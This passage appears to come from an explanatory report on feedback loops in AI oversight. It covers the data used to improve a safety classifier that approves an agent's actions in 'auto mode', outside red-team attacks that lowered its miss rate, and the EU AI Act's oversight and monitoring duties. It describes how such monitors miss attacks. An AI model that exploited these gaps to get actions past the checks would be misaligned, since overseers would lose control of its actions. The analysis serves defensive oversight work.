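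The slowest loop involves the data used to improve the classifier. Anthropic collected its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. As auto mode replaces manual approval, people will refuse fewer actions, which leaves fewer known errors to learn from. Actions that the classifier wrongly allows may then go unrecorded, like attacks in cases that an alert agent has closed. Auditing a random sample of the actions it allows would help prevent this.

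Outside testing can also correct the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial examples, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier. Across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed. However, the test used designed attacks rather than ordinary mistakes.

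### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops directly, but only in systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring or credit scoring. The alert-triage agent would probably fall outside this class, because the Act's introductory recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from its definition of safety components. But an AI system the company used to evaluate its analysts' performance would fall under the Act's employment category.

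If a high-risk system continues to learn after it goes on sale or into use, Article 15 requires its developers to remove or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also take suitable measures against any such loops. The article doesn't set a limit on loop gain or prescribe a particular test.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, reject or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since people warned about AI errors in Vicente and Matute's research still followed the bad advice almost as often as people who weren't warned. The article does not generally require a person to approve every action, so an automated reviewer can support human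 oversight but cannot replace it.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. It does not specifically mention gradual changes in operators, but a provider needs data on operators to know whether human oversight still works, and much of that data belongs to the companies that use the system.

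The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk uses it lists, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety laws. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Guides based on the 2024 version may give the wrong dates, so companies should check the latest consolidated text of the law.

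The Act does not define "continue to learn", so it is unclear whether Article 15 covers an agent with a fixed model and a changing memory. Learning could mean only retraining, or it could also include changes to memory. The broader reading is supported by the Act's regulation of whole systems, not just models, and by its recitals, which describe adaptiveness as a self-learning ability that lets a system change while in use. It also fits the purpose of Article 15 better, at least for saved verdicts and lessons, because an agent that retrieves its own wrong verdict is using a past output as a new input. Articles 14 and 72 apply to a high-risk system on either reading.
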